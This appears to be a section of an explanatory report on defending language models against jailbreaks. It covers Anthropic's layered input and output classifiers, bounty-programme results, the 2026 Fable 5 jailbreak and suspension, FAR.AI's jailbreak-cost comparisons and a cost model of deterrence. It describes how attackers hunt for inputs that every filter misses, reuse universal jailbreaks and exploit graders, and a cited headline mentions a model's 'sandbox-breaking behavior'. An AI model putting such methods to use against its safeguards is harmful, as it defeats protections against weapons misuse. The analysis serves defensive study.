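A human reviewer sees a message after the attacker has finished it, so the reviewer moves last. The attacker also can't calculate which small change would alter a person's judgement, or easily get the same person to judge thousands of messages.

The drawback of human review is the workload. In the earlier example of rare attacks, only 95 of 10,094 alarms were real. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need 168 hours to find those 95. In practice, they can examine only what the classifier selects, so they never see an attack that it confidently passes. People also make mistakes. Yuan and colleagues made several kinds of evasive phishing page, and most kinds fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did. Good public measurements of how many attacks reviewers stop are hard to find.

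### Several layers

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the second filter adds nothing. An informed attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so filters whose errors seem independent on ordinary attacks may give less protection against this attacker. Using several filters still makes the best attack harder to find, because the same change has to get the message past every filter without ruining it.

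Layers can also increase false alarms. If either filter can block an input and each wrongly flags 1% of innocent inputs, together they can block almost 2% of them. An operator can avoid this by using the first filter only to select inputs for the second to check, but then any attack the first filter misses gets through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports unusually detailed measurements of layered filters for language models. The filters are designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field.

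### How Anthropic trained the first classifiers

The training data are mostly synthetic. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model without safety training to generate questions and answers in each category. They also translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them using known jailbreaks, generated new attacks, and added harmless material collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

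The classifier that reads answers has to judge them before they are complete. After each token, a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. Once that estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters is the highest score reached so far. With zₜ for the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ for the function that converts a score into a probability, training uses

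p = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω × the largest σ(z) up to token t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Starting with the score at every token makes training stable, and ending with the highest score matches how the system works in use.

### Testing with paid attackers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

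None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions at that standard, though nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Many of the higher scores came from exploiting the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think those answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

The participants knew the system's general design and, for most of the programme, learned which answers had passed before trying again. They did not have the classifiers' parameters, so they were far from perfectly informed. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of real traffic.

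To measure each layer, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The first figure is low probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters.

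A second version, built to stop questions about chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests that included unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. It refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues set its thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme attacked this version, so the strong result against people comes from a different system than the low refusal rate.

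### A cheaper successor

Further testing found weaknesses in the first design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to select suspicious conversations using little compute.

They settled on a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the protected model already produces while it writes. For one model of 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate classifier. For those conversations, the final score is

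z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts' errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. It may also be harder for an outsider to copy, because the probe depends on the model's internal activations, which users of a closed model can't see.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems on people who tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk flaw" is a method that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

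| System | Running cost, first design = 100 | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. It flagged one in 2,000 requests in a month of real traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the share of innocent requests it flagged could be lower than that.

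The fall in cost is well established, but the gain in robustness over the first design is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal an expected 3.7 high-risk flaws, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The bounty programmes also didn't include every kind of attacker. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

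### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a public test of this approach. Within days of the model's release on June 9, researchers at Amazon found a technique for getting past its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By Anthropic's account, the technique revealed no capability that weaker models lacked. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests than before.

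That 99% applies to one known technique, as does Lowd and Meek's retraining result. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak reaches only material inside this safety margin. The company later narrowed the margin. That August, it cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic called its safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

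Independent tests found that the cost of jailbreaking a model differs widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a cost above $14,200. It attributes the difference to several independent layers of defence working together.

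Those attacks came from a fixed toolkit, and experts who adapt to a particular system do better. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In May 2026, The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

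Older attacks are also becoming less effective. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall writes for 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks through a bounty programme. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because the model's suspension cut testing short. These results fit a pattern in which safeguards have become much harder to beat but can still be beaten.

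### When a beatable filter still deters

An attacker who wants money will stop if each success costs more than it earns. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of making it, and a the value of the account that the attacker loses when it fails. If attempts are independent, then

expected cost per success = [c + (1 − q) a] / q

Suppose an attempt costs $1, the filter stops 99% of attempts, and each stopped attempt loses the attacker a $4 account. Each success then costs an average of (1 + 0.99 × 4) / 0.01, or $496. If a success is worth $200, the attack loses money. If the attacker kept the accounts, a success would cost only $100 and the attack would be profitable. When stopped attempts do lose accounts, the filter deters this attacker as long as it stops more than about 97.5% of attempts.

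The measures affect different parts of this formula. Layers reduce q, while reputation and identity checks raise a. Query limits make it more expensive to learn how to increase q. None of these measures requires a filter that withstands the best attack.

The calculation changes if the attacker can reuse a successful method. Suppose the first success still costs $496, each repeat costs $1, and the method works n times before the operator blocks it. The average cost is then about

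$496 / n + $1

The attack becomes profitable at the third use, when the average falls to about $166. After 100 uses, it is about $6. Fast retraining matters here because it keeps n small. A universal jailbreak does the opposite. If finding one costs $14,200 and it works for 1,000 requests, the search adds only about $14 to each. (FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools and are not market prices.)

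Reuse also matters for dangerous projects that take many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to suggest that their classifiers could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets with them. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak violates the independence assumption, because a method that works for one step will probably work for most of the others.

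AI companies have begun to rate jailbreaks on similar grounds. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, released a draft scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to find and use (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to reuse can therefore still be serious.

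Deterrence also fails when a single success can cause enormous harm. Someone who wants to kill many people may not care that an attack costs more than it earns, and a well-funded group can easily afford $14,200. Even a low success rate is dangerous if there are enough attempts. At one high-risk flaw per 198,000 attempts, a million similar attempts would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. An email provider can accept that some spam gets through because each message does little damage, but an operator guarding against weapons of mass destruction can't treat a successful attack as routine.

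Even successful deterrence may only move the attacker elsewhere. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model can try another. The weakest of the four models it tested cost $58 to beat.
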